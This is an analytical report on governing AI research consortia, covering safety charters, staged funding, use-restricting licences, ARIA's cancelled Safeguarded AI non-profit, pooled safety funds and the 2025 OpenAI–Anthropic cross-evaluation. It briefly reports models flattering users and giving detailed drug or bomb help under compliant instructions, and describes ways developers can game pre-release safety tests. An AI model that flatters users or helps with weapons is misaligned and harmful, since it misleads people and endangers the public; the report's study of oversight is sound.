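*The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) is the fullest recent review of research on scientific teams. It was written by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The committee concluded that larger teams take more effort to coordinate, because they involve more people, institutions and time zones, and that they can split into separate projects with separate aims. It described many large collaborations as teams of teams, whose members can put their own team's goals ahead of the shared one.

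The National Academies committee also reported that teams spanning disciplines, organisations or long distances often produce better results and have more impact. Much of the favourable evidence comes from published papers. In 2008, for example, Benjamin Jones, Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi found, in 4.2 million papers, that collaborations between universities had the highest impact when they included a top university. Such data leave out collaborations that fell apart before publishing anything. Cummings and Kiesler started from funded projects, which may explain why their findings seem to contradict the committee's. Working across institutions may well make successful projects better while also increasing the number that disappoint.

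The committee advises teams to write a charter at the start that records who does what and how they will settle disputes. Teams of teams should also name the people who will link the component groups. The committee recommends that members meet in person when they need to solve a problem or build trust, and that they review what went well and badly after each major step. A 2015 report from the same institution had suggested giving each site fairly independent tasks, so that its staff need less frequent contact with other sites.

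The committee called much of the evidence "anecdotal or correlational". Few researchers have run experiments on science teams, and most of the findings come from other kinds of team. For instance, reviews after a task improved performance by about 25% in one pooled analysis, but few of the teams were scientific. A later analysis classed teams of 6 to 16 members as large. Most research on charters studied students or other teams outside science, and the charters tended not to improve performance directly.

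Evidence on remote work is also limited. The National Academies committee cited a study of more than 48,000 staff at an Indian technology firm. When the staff moved from the office to their homes, they submitted as many ideas as before but of lower average quality, and when they later split their time between the two, they submitted fewer. The study covered only one firm, and its staff were not trying to work with another organisation. The committee found it unclear whether collaboration software makes science teams more effective.

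Charters and reviews take a few days of meetings, so a consortium can reasonably adopt them on weak evidence, but it should look for better evidence before paying for an elaborate management structure.

### What carries over to AI projects

The finding most likely to apply to AI consortia is that each extra institution makes a project harder to coordinate, because their members also have separate budgets, contracts and patent rules. Coordination is probably even harder for AI consortia, since companies have more valuable secrets to protect than most university departments, and governments increasingly treat research as a security matter. American institutions with more than $50 million in federal research funding must already follow rules on cybersecurity, foreign travel and export controls. In an AI consortium with members in several countries, one member may be legally unable to share what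 another needs.

Poor coordination would probably also do more damage to a shared model than to a university project. If four universities on a grant stop talking to one another, each can still publish papers and train students, which the investigators can report as outcomes. Four groups preparing one training run have only the model to report. The university studies may therefore understate the risk for pre-training and overstate it for tests and translations, which groups can finish separately.

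AI developers have an advantage in that they can check much of each other's work automatically. A shared set of tests can show within minutes that new code is incompatible with the rest, and two groups can compare small models on the same benchmark without agreeing on the theory behind them. Researchers in less computational fields often need a long conversation to discover that their results do not fit together.

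Dividing responsibility is harder when methods change quickly. A university team can often keep the same division of tasks for a whole grant, but an AI consortium may find after six months that one partner's task no longer matters. If the grant agreement fixes the tasks, as OpenGPT-X's did, the partners may have to renegotiate the agreement. It should instead make each partner responsible for an area, such as data or evaluation, and let the steering committee change the tasks within that area.

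Rivalry most hinders the other activity that predicted success, passing on knowledge. The investigators Cummings and Kiesler studied generally had reasons to help one another, because they shared a grant and could share the credit for papers. A company that explains its training methods to a competitor, however, may lose customers, so telling rival companies to communicate more will achieve little, even if their meetings are good.

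A consortium of rivals should therefore divide the work so that members have to share as little secret knowledge as possible. Each could deliver a finished dataset or tool that passes an agreed test, and keep its method to itself. For work that requires sharing methods, such as the training run, the host organisation could employ the engineers under an agreement that limits what they may take back to any one company. This would cost more and give the host more power, but far fewer links between members would depend on competitors' goodwill.

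## How a safety objective is made binding

An agreed test works well for a dataset or tool because the partners can see whether it passes. Safety is harder to specify, and many projects settle for a declaration of good intentions. A safety objective is a stated aim of preventing harm from the system being built. It is binding only if the members have agreed what they will measure, who has the authority to act on the result, at what point that person can stop the work, and what happens if the system fails.

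A consortium could make a stated aim such as "We will protect people's privacy" binding by agreeing that training cannot start until a detector finds 95% of the passwords in a sample of the data. The head of data could withhold the corpus until then, and the project would give up its computing slot if the detector was late. The members might have chosen the wrong threshold, but they could check whether the detector had met it.

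### Charters

Many projects start with a charter, which the members apply to themselves. BigScience's participants drafted theirs together, and specialists in ethics and law revised it. Akiki and colleagues recount that the participants adopted the latest version through a questionnaire, which limited discussion of individual points but reached people who had no time for ethical debates.

BigScience's charter commits contributors to inclusivity, openness and responsibility, and holds them accountable individually and as a group. Anyone who disagreed with a value could object "at appropriate times and places". But the charter contains no measure of harm and no penalty, and it mentions no one with the power to halt the work. Participants promised to release the model openly while "taking into account the risks", without deciding which risks would rule out a release.

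Almost any decision is compatible with a charter this general, so nobody needs to evade it. In practice, it also lapses once the people who wrote it leave. BigScience's charter was still useful, because the participants who wrote the model's licence drew on it.

### Funding conditions and safety budgets

A funder can withhold money or computing time until it has seen evidence, such as test results from an independent laboratory. ARIA attached conditions to its planned £18 million grant. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge requires the winner to comply with the law, which adds little to its existing obligations.

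Safety conditions work best when the funder releases money or computing time in stages, because it has nothing left to withhold after the last instalment. BigScience did much of its computing outside the final training run, so France could have granted some hours first and held back the rest until it saw safety results. Even while it can still withhold support, a funder that has publicly backed a project may accept weak evidence to avoid the embarrassment of cancelling it.

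Members can also reserve money for safety work only. The host or steering committee can check the accounts, but managers can get round the rule by labelling ordinary engineering as safety work, or by spending the money after they have settled the design.

BigCode's privacy labelling was a small expense, but any delay to it would have delayed everything after it in the project. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) reports that Hugging Face paid $39,000 to the crowd-workers who labelled private information in 12,000 samples of code. At an assumed $2 an hour for chip time, StarCoderBase's training run would have cost about $640,000, so the labelling added about 6%.

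The resulting detector scored 90% on a measure that combines the share of private items it finds with the share of items it flags that are private. If both shares were 90%, it would miss one private item in ten. Privacy came close to being a binding objective, since the team had already rejected existing tools for not meeting its requirements. However, Hughes and colleagues give no score below which the team would have stopped the training run.

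### Tests before scaling up and before release

Developers often train a small model before a large one, which lets them look for dangers using less computing power. BigCode trained SantaCoder, with 1.1 billion weights, in late 2022 and StarCoder, with 15.5 billion, in early 2023. Between the two runs, an evaluation group with the power to delay the larger one could have carried out a formal safety test. BigScience planned to evaluate BLOOM during and after the final phase of training, when it would already have used most of its computing grant.

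Evaluators need a threshold and enough data to apply it. If they try n prompts and see no dangerous answers, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, or about 1% for 300 prompts. Jernite and colleagues acknowledged a related limit in their own tests, which could expose biases but could not show that a model had none.

Developers can evade a test by choosing easy prompts or by training the model on the questions. They can also move the threshold after seeing the result, unless they fixed it in advance, as physicists do with their methods of analysis. A small model may also pass without any manipulation by its developers, because it lacks an ability that the larger model will have.

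A release review is the last chance to stop an open-weight model. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or later deployment. Microsoft said in 2023 that GPT-4 had gone through this process. But a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance, reportedly against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation.

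The two companies had agreed on what would trigger a review and who would carry it out, but Microsoft could run the model without waiting for the result. A consortium faces the same risk whenever several members hold the weights. The host can reduce this risk by keeping the only complete copy until the review is over.

Launch dates put pressure on reviewers too. In 2024 OpenAI had little time to test GPT-4o, so its leaders agreed on a fallback. If the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested, an OpenAI representative said in an account carried by the Sun Journal. A fallback makes it much easier to refuse a release, and a consortium could readily copy the idea. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, however, could only advise the company's leaders. Tests by a rival laboratory, which gains nothing from the launch, could give reviewers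 more independent evidence.

### Use-restricting licences and monitoring

Once the weights are public, the licence is the main control the developers have left. BigScience first considered banning commercial use. Jernite and colleagues explain that the participants could not define such use clearly, and that it often mattered less to the risk of harm than other features of an application. BigScience instead wrote a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which lets anyone use and share BLOOM except for 13 listed purposes.

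BigScience (2022) banned using its model to impersonate people, give medical advice, predict who will commit a crime, or publish generated text without disclosing that a machine wrote it, among other uses. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version has to impose the same bans on the next user.

The licensor is "the participants of BigScience", who never formed a legal entity. It is unclear which of them would decide to sue or pay for the lawyers, and who could grant an exception. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a guide to a later version of the licence, advises people with a harmless but forbidden use to ask the licensor for permission. A clinic that wanted to use BLOOM to explain test results would presumably have had to ask Hugging Face.

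BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, which is hardly possible once someone has a private copy of the model. *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, BigCode's guide to its first model licence, states that the models have no built-in mechanism for remote restriction, though a company that serves a model over the internet can cut off a customer. BigCode added a ban on producing malware and dropped BigScience's requirement that users make reasonable efforts to run the latest version.

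Someone also has to detect breaches. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found that tools for this are severely lacking. Scanning software can find a model in public code but is much less able to detect what people do with the model, and small developers may struggle to investigate. The paper suggests a public channel for complaints and better methods of tracing text or images to the model that produced them.

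Even the use of a dataset is hard to monitor. BigCode planned to update its training dataset every three months, and 44 people had opted out of it in time for StarCoder. Its terms require users to switch to the latest version, but people had downloaded the dataset 50,200 times by May 2023, and BigCode has no obvious way to check that they comply.

### What is known about compliance

The largest study of compliance, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), traced popular models into about 136,000 public software projects to check whether the projects followed the models' licence terms. In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project that could be classified, the project's licence conflicted with the model's. Only 0.4% of the projects that used a model with an AI-specific licence followed its terms.

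These rates depend heavily on the rules used to compare licences. A set of EU rules that doesn't cover AI-specific terms gave a conflict rate of 3.2%, and an earlier academic set gave 1.1%. Some of the projects may also not have broken any licence terms. A programmer who publishes code that downloads BLOOM from Hugging Face has not passed on the weights, and users receive them under the original licence.

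Jewitt and colleagues calculate that choosing a different licence would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts, so carelessness probably explains more of them than defiance. Their comparison of licences shows that users of the software often see no trace of the bans, but they did not examine whether anyone had used a model for a forbidden purpose.

### Objections to use restrictions

Open-source developers object in principle to any limit on what people use software for, and BigCode accepts that its licence is not open-source. Honest users also can't be sure what the restrictions mean, since no court has settled the question. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, moved from a restricted licence to an open-source one and back again. DeepSeek placed use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. Among licensed models, McDuff and colleagues found use restrictions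 on 12.1% and ordinary open-source licences on 61.5%.

The legal objection is more damaging. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably does not protect weights, which leaves little for a developer to license. A contract might still bind the person who accepted it, but not a stranger who finds the model's output online. When they wrote, no developer had sought damages or a court order over such terms, even though people were using open image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. San Francisco's City Attorney had sued website owners over such pictures. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses to forbid.

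Supporters reply that a licence that has never been enforced can still deter people, because it could be. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), an early argument for these licences, says they can complement legislation and help establish norms. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of the later BigScience licence, accepts that terms can be worthwhile even if they don't always work, but warns that a lawsuit may win little more than the defendant's promise to stop.

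The reply is convincing for companies with legal departments, which have reputations to protect and may reach millions of users, but weak for a fraudster with a private copy of the model. A consortium should use a licence to guide well-meaning users, but should not release weights on the assumption that the licence will prevent serious misuse.

### Rewarding what the project can measure

BigCode's technical goal was to match OpenAI's Codex on named coding benchmarks. For social effects, the project promised only a "best-effort approach". Many projects set firmer goals for capability than for social effects because capability is easier to measure.

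Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why it can be harmful to reward only the measured task. Suppose an engineer spends c hours raising benchmark scores and s hours on safety. The project sees only a noisy measure of c, which we can write as x = c + ε, and pays

wage = αx + β

where ε is luck, α is the bonus rate and β is fixed pay. Let the value of the work to the project be √(c × s), so a model with no safety work is worthless. The engineer is content to work 40 hours without a bonus, and working T hours has a personal cost of (T − 40)²/20. The numbers are only an illustration.

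| Pay | Benchmark hours | Safety hours | Value | Engineer's cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Bonus of 1 per benchmark hour | 50 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Bonus of 0.5 per hour on either task | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 1.25 | 21.25 |

If a project pays an engineer a bonus only for benchmark results, the engineer works harder but neglects safety, because time spent on safety earns no bonus, and the project loses everything. A fixed wage is better. Paying for both benchmark results and safety is better still, but only if the project can measure safety. If that measure is noisy, the gain is smaller, because engineers who dislike risk want extra pay for accepting an uncertain bonus.

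The model makes the strong assumptions that pay rises in a straight line with the measure, that the engineer finds an hour on either task equally tiring, and that safety is essential to the value of the work. It also assumes that engineers with no bonus divide their time as instructed but do not care about safety for its own sake. Many BigCode participants clearly did care, which helps explain why they did the privacy work anyway. The danger is greater in a project that depends on a prize or investors. EUROPA's members, for instance, must try to outperform the best existing systems.

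Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. A consortium could apply this by putting safety testers on fixed pay, outside the team that earns credit for benchmark scores. The separation can never be complete, because the engineers who train a model also make choices that affect its safety. The economists warn that tasks such as output and quality cannot always be split between workers.

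### Who can stop the work

In the same model, it is never best to make two people jointly responsible for one task, because the employer then has to compensate both for the same bad luck. Shared projects have another reason to avoid joint responsibility, because each member may assume that someone else will act. BigScience's charter made everyone accountable. Hugging Face had the final say in practice, but the charter did not oblige the company to use that power on safety grounds.

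Letting members vote on whether to stop work leaves a trade-off between missing dangers and halting safe models. Suppose each of seven members independently has a 60% chance of spotting a real danger and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If four must agree before the work stops, they stop a dangerous model only 71% of the time. If any one of them can stop it, they almost always catch the danger, but they also halt 30% of safe models. In practice, the members would rely on similar tests and miss the same dangers, so the one-member rule would catch fewer dangers than this calculation suggests.

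A consortium can get most of the benefit by letting any member pause the work for 72 hours while one named safety officer decides whether it continues. A false alarm during BLOOM's training run would have wasted about 2.6% of the GPU-hours, and a pause before release would waste far less compute because no chips would sit idle. The host should employ the officer for a fixed term and give the officer control over access to the weights. Otherwise a member with its own copy could ignore the decision, as Microsoft reportedly did with GPT-4.

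## ARIA's attempt to fund an organisation along with a research agenda

In 2025 ARIA tried to set up a host organisation that would have had this kind of control from the start. The £18 million non-profit would have developed powerful AI behind strong security, under a board whose sole mission was to keep decisions about the technology in the public interest. Applicants had to design the organisation as well as the research. ARIA cancelled the plan before choosing anyone to run the organisation.

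### Proofs of safety

The non-profit would have done the machine-learning work in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that ARIA began in 2024. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, directed the programme, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was its scientific director.

Developers usually test an AI system on examples, which cannot cover every situation it will meet. ARIA wanted guarantees that covered every situation in a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. Researchers would keep an advanced AI system isolated and use it to produce narrower tools, each with a proof of safety. For a tool that balances an electricity grid, the work would go roughly like this:

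1. Engineers, with help from less powerful AI assistants, write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe.
2. The isolated AI system designs a controller and searches for a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A separate, much simpler program checks the proof. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so this program can be small enough for people to trust.
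4. Once the controller is running, a monitor compares the real grid with the model, and a more cautious backup controller can take over if a safety check fails.

We can write the guarantee as

P(harm within time T | model M, controller π) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest risk the engineers will accept. If ε is one in a million for a single day, the risk over a year could be as high as 365 in a million, or about one in 2,700. The guarantee is also only as good as M. If the engineers forget that two power lines share a pylon, the checker could approve a controller that blacks out a city when the pylon falls.

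ARIA called this set of checks a "gatekeeper" and hoped that working examples would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. It also wanted to answer the objection that AI with proofs of safety would be too expensive to compete.

### How the parts depended on each other

ARIA divided the programme into three technical areas. The first would produce the mathematical language and software for writing models and checking proofs. ARIA funded 22 projects on the underlying theory, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* put the budget for the software at £14.2 million. The second, Technical Area 2 (TA2), was the machine-learning non-profit. Teams in the third area would apply the results to real problems, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams began this work.

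The non-profit was to approve the software teams' requirements by May 2026, about five months after its work was due to start. A new organisation would have needed to hire engineers, secure its computers and settle those requirements almost at once. The theory teams were to hand over the full definition of the language in September 2026. A year later the software teams would finish their code and pass it to the non-profit to maintain. ARIA expected the application teams to deliver working products by the end of 2027, leaving them only three or four months to use the finished software. If the non-profit had started late, the other two areas would probably have fallen behind too.

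### A competition in two phases

ARIA began its search for founders in August 2024, when it invited individuals and existing organisations to express interest in a single non-profit (*Request for EOI TA2*, 2024). It opened the first phase of the competition in April 2025. It offered up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time staff, a total of £1 million for 3.5 months of planning. The teams could meet Dalrymple and Bengio at least twice and spend some of the money on legal advice about setting up an organisation.

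ARIA reserved the right to share one applicant's general ideas on governance with the others, except those specific to that team, such as ideas about its recruits. Teams could therefore learn from one another's governance plans while still competing on staff and research. The possibility of sharing might have led a team to hold back its best ideas, but ARIA let applicants raise objections.

The second phase opened in June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October. ARIA would make one award of £18 million, and teams that had not received planning money could still apply. ARIA had warned in April that it might choose no team if none inspired enough confidence.

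For-profit companies and universities could not host the work directly, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. Either could instead create an affiliated non-profit, which could share the parent's name, staff and money but needed its own board and legal structure. ARIA gave the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, as one model for universities.

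The security rules covered the weights and any concrete ideas about algorithms. ARIA had gone further in its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, where it expected much of the research to stay private and the non-profit to keep most of its inventions as trade secrets rather than patent them. ARIA also encouraged the non-profit to share information with foreign partners when this would help make their systems compatible and safe. The staff would have had to decide case by case whether a partner's need for a result justified the risk of a leak.

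Applicants also needed other funders to promise at least £3.6 million, 20% of ARIA's grant. Those funders could make their promises conditional on ARIA's award, so this was in effect an assurance contract. ARIA also encouraged letters from researchers who would join if the team won. The promises and letters let a new team show that others believed in it before it had any money. But ARIA required only that the £3.6 million come from a source other than itself, so a large AI company could apparently have met the requirement by funding its own affiliate. That would have shown little about what independent funders thought of the team.

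With the minimum outside money, the non-profit would have had £21.6 million for two years. Assuming each person cost £200,000 a year, 30 staff would have cost £12 million, leaving £9.6 million for chips, security and other costs. That might have been enough to adapt an existing frontier model, as ARIA intended, but not to train a competitive one. The non-profit would therefore have needed either an open-weight model or a company willing to share its model's weights, and such a company could have gained influence over the non-profit.

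### The nine organisational questions

ARIA asked applicants five technical questions and nine organisational ones. The technical questions concerned the research directions, the use of AI to speed up the research, the division of staff and money, the measures of success and the expected progress. The organisational questions were more detailed:

| Subject | What applicants had to explain |
|---|---|
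| Mission | The purpose of the organisation |
| Legal structure | Its legal form, how to make features such as non-profit status hard to change, and how to choose, replace and motivate the board |
| Money and inventions | How to become financially independent of ARIA, when to release inventions, and how to stop a spin-off or an exclusive licence from taking them away |
| Security | Which parts of the work needed most protection, and how to provide it |
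| Incentives | How to align the staff's interests with the mission, and how to get chips and money without weakening the governance |
| Recruitment | How to hire leading researchers and, if necessary, a full-time chief executive |
| Management | Roles, project management, culture and the location of the office |
| Benefit to the UK | How to work with British bodies such as the AI Security Institute and keep most of the work in the country |
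| International cooperation | How to work with foreign institutes and AI companies, share safety information and avoid a race |

ARIA asked them mainly because of the danger of misuse. If an AI system can find a plan that meets any specification, a criminal could write a harmful specification. ARIA therefore wanted a review of every decision to publish, give access to a model, grant a commercial licence or release weights, even when the recipients were the programme's own application teams. It also planned for a separate group of researchers to look for weaknesses in how the non-profit made these decisions.

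The questions about legal form and ownership were meant to stop a later restructuring from undoing the original mission. A board that serves the public has little power if the organisation's managers can move the technology to a commercial spin-off. ARIA admitted it did not know which governance structure would be best, and left applicants to propose one.

Applicants could use up to 10 pages for the technical answers and up to 40 for the organisational ones, an average of two pages per technical question and more than four per organisational question. They could not use both allowances in full, because the 50-page limit also covered a summary and information about the team, so the ratio exaggerates how much weight ARIA gave to organisation. ARIA listed the ability to do the research and the ability to build a sound organisation around it as separate selection criteria, along with motivation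 and benefit to the UK, and gave no numerical weights.

ARIA clearly believed that a brilliant research team with poor governance should not get the money. However, its stated reasons were mostly about keeping a dangerous technology under control. A funder could ask all nine questions without accepting the general argument that organisational skill decides whether a joint project succeeds.

### Why ARIA cancelled it

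Dalrymple explained the cancellation in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025. For a year, he said, every new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI can complete, showed the same trend. He now expected that many of the capabilities ARIA wanted to fund would "come online soon by default".

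Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select no team. He had not considered stopping the process at that stage until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. They seem to have decided around the 1 October deadline, some weeks before the interview appeared. ARIA said it cancelled because the value of a dedicated team was falling, so the cancellation is little evidence of the applicants' quality.

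We can express Dalrymple's reasoning as

value added = result with the team − result without the team

with both results measured at the end of the project. Suppose existing tools solve 20% of a set of test problems, and a team expects to reach 80% by the end of 2027. If ordinary models would reach 30% by then, the team adds 50 percentage points. If they would reach 75%, it adds only 5, for the same £18 million. ARIA had asked applicants to make this kind of forecast, assuming that general AI progress would not slow down.

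Dalrymple's forecast was probably right about writing code and searching for proofs. It was less clearly right about physical systems, where researchers also need an accurate model of the world. In its revised plan of May 2026, ARIA still thought it might be impractical to find a conventional proof that a neural network would keep a power grid stable. METR's tests of software work provide little evidence about that problem.

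Even if commercial models can do what the non-profit would have done, as forecast, the governance problem remains. People can misuse those models in the same ways, and ARIA cannot make the companies answer its nine questions. This is a weak reason to have continued, since an £18 million non-profit could not have governed the companies' models either. But ARIA lost a chance to show companies and other governments how a more carefully governed laboratory might work.

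### What replaced the non-profit

ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical language and software. It now wants large numbers of AI agents to produce code and designs with machine-checked proofs using these tools. Work on the tools is open-source or permissively licensed by default, almost the opposite of the secrecy planned for the non-profit. Dalrymple wants frontier companies to use the tools in training their models, which would make the models better at writing proofs and, in turn, make the tools more useful.

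ARIA also decided that international agreement on gatekeepers was unlikely to come in time, and turned to making society more resilient to AI. It dropped the next funding round for applications such as power grids, but let existing projects finish. ARIA said events had disproved its earlier hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

Most of the new applications are in cybersecurity. Ordinary testing finds some of the flaws in a program, whereas a proof can rule out whole classes of them if the specification is right. Such proofs used to take a lot of work. According to ARIA, verifying 9,300 lines of an operating-system kernel called seL4 took about 27 person-years, or roughly one line per person per day. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of this work.

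In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for three to six "Blue Teams" to build and verify software and one "Red Team" to attack it. The work runs in eight-week cycles. A Blue Team builds for six weeks, the Red Team attacks for one, and in the last week the Blue Team reviews the results and agrees a new target with ARIA. Because the target changes each cycle, neither side can be stuck for long with one that AI progress has made too easy.

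These teams need much less organisation than the non-profit would have needed. ARIA expected a typical Blue Team to have two to four technical staff and asked for a proposal of no more than five pages. Companies and universities could apply. The one firm organisational rule ARIA kept was that nobody could serve on both the Blue and Red sides, so that the people who test the software have no stake in its success.

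By November 2026 ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include code used on millions of Android devices and software to contain AI agents. In early December ARIA was still accepting proposals from more Blue Teams. The programme is due to end in 2027, so there are no final results yet.

The programme also changed director in spring 2026. Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, replaced Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, because a deadline encourages them to act quickly and drop work that is failing. ARIA still listed Ammann as director in mid-October, but in late November the team list on its website included no director and gave no explanation. This could mean another change of director or just an edit to the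 page.

### Planning an organisation while AI changes

Nobody has tested ARIA's design, so it is unclear whether a board would have refused a profitable licence or a security team would have kept out a spy. The nine questions are a useful checklist for a consortium, but they show only what one funder thought mattered, and the answers might have failed in practice.

The two-phase competition was partly tested and limited the loss. ARIA had committed at most £1 million of a possible £19 million, about 5%, when it cancelled. That figure excludes the work of applicants who had no planning grant and may have been finishing a 50-page proposal at the time. A funder in a fast-moving field should review the need for a project before inviting full proposals, and again before the deadline. It could also pay the teams it asks for plans to publish their governance proposals, so that the work is useful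 even without an award.

ARIA's timetable was probably too slow for its technical aims. The planned start in early 2026 was about 17 months after the August 2024 request, and the grant would then have lasted two years. A funder can shorten the wait by paying a small team to start immediately, but a hastily formed board and weak security would have defeated ARIA's purpose.

ARIA could instead have given the organisation duties that would remain useful whoever built the best models, such as maintaining software, reviewing releases and testing other developers' systems. The non-profit was supposed to maintain the programme's code from 2027. Because of the cancellation, ARIA was still working out in May 2026 who would maintain the code after the programme ended.

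## Safety research that competing laboratories and governments fund or run together

While ARIA was looking for a team to run its non-profit, it joined a fund that supports safety research at dozens of existing institutions. Anthropic backed the same fund, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. These companies compete for customers, but they can share some safety work without giving away a commercial advantage. For example, a test of whether a model will help someone build a bomb does not make the model better at writing software. Every developer also has a reason to support this work, because all of them would suffer if an accident at one led to strict new laws.

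Rivals have shared safety work in three main ways:

| Arrangement | What the members share | What they withhold | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Money, computing time and advice | Unreleased models, training methods and internal research | Usually the researchers who receive grants |
| Mutual testing | Access to released models, and test results | Weights, training data and unreleased models | Each company, on the other's models |
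| Joint exercise by government institutes | Test questions, translations, software and staff | Tests that touch on national security | The institutes together |

### Two pooled funds

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The project funds alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. New backers had raised the total to £27 million by early 2026, when the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that total.

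Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 and assigned its own researchers to help those applicants improve their plans. A separate panel, which excluded the researchers who had helped, then reviewed the full proposals. Sixty projects won grants. In one, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how to design rules and incentives around AI systems. In another, a Stanford group is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

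Grant recipients own what they invent, but the fund gets a free licence to use it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). There is no general rule on publication, and any limits depend on which backer pays for a project. Private investors who buy a stake in a company may want more secrecy than a government would.

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round in summer 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

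The AI Safety Fund is smaller and more closely tied to the companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, set it up with several philanthropic donors in October 2023. It has just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. In December 2025 the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who share over $5 million. Their projects include testing whether AI agents could help cause large-scale harm and building tools to detect agents that secretly pursue their own aims.

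The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, originally ran the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. A group founded by the largest developers therefore manages money for research on the dangers of their products. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks".

### Who chooses the questions

Critics of company-funded pools worry that a company can influence research without suppressing any results, by paying for work on questions whose answers it would find acceptable. It might prefer to fund a study of how criminals could misuse a model rather than one of whether its managers rushed the launch. The AI Safety Fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, which are serious subjects but don't include how the companies make decisions.

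The best evidence for this worry comes from medicine. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies paid for by drug and device makers were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than other studies. In a 2018 review, Alice Fabbri and colleagues found that company funding tended to draw scientists towards studying products the companies could sell.

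Defenders of pooled funds reply that an independent panel limits this influence. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that its grant did not affect how the Alignment Project selects projects, and only paid for more of those that had already passed review. Full proposals were due in October 2025, months before OpenAI announced its contribution, which supports this account. However, the Alignment Project's rules let some funders also score applications by their own methods. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the project's advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board.

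Older industries provide evidence both for and against the independence of industry-funded research. The US government and carmakers have jointly paid for the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, since 1980. In 2000 a team it funded re-examined two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death, and largely confirmed their findings, even though stricter pollution rules would cost carmakers money. The American tobacco industry's research council had a board of outside scientists, but industry lawyers chose some projects themselves, and much of the other research had little to do with whether smoking causes disease.

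The AI Safety Fund, whose funders include OpenAI, supported the Virology Capabilities Test, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. In 2025 the test's developers found that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on practical laboratory questions. The fund has therefore supported at least one project that produced alarming findings about a funder's product, though a company may not mind a test that also shows how capable its model is.

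An independent panel can stop a donor from choosing the winners, but it has less power over which subjects the fund invites proposals on or whether donors give again. The Alignment Project is better protected from donor influence than the AI Safety Fund because a government body runs it and its call for proposals was much broader. Both funds could let outsiders check for bias by publishing anonymised summaries of the proposals they rejected.

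### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and they published the results on 27 August. Each company switched off some external filters that would have blocked the other's tests. They exchanged findings before publication to avoid misunderstandings. Anthropic's testers could not run tests that required access to a model's private reasoning.

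*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude played users in long conversations with the models, and a Claude model scored the replies. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more worrying. When their instructions encouraged compliance, they often gave detailed help with making drugs or bombs, and a simple request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them when they were wrong.

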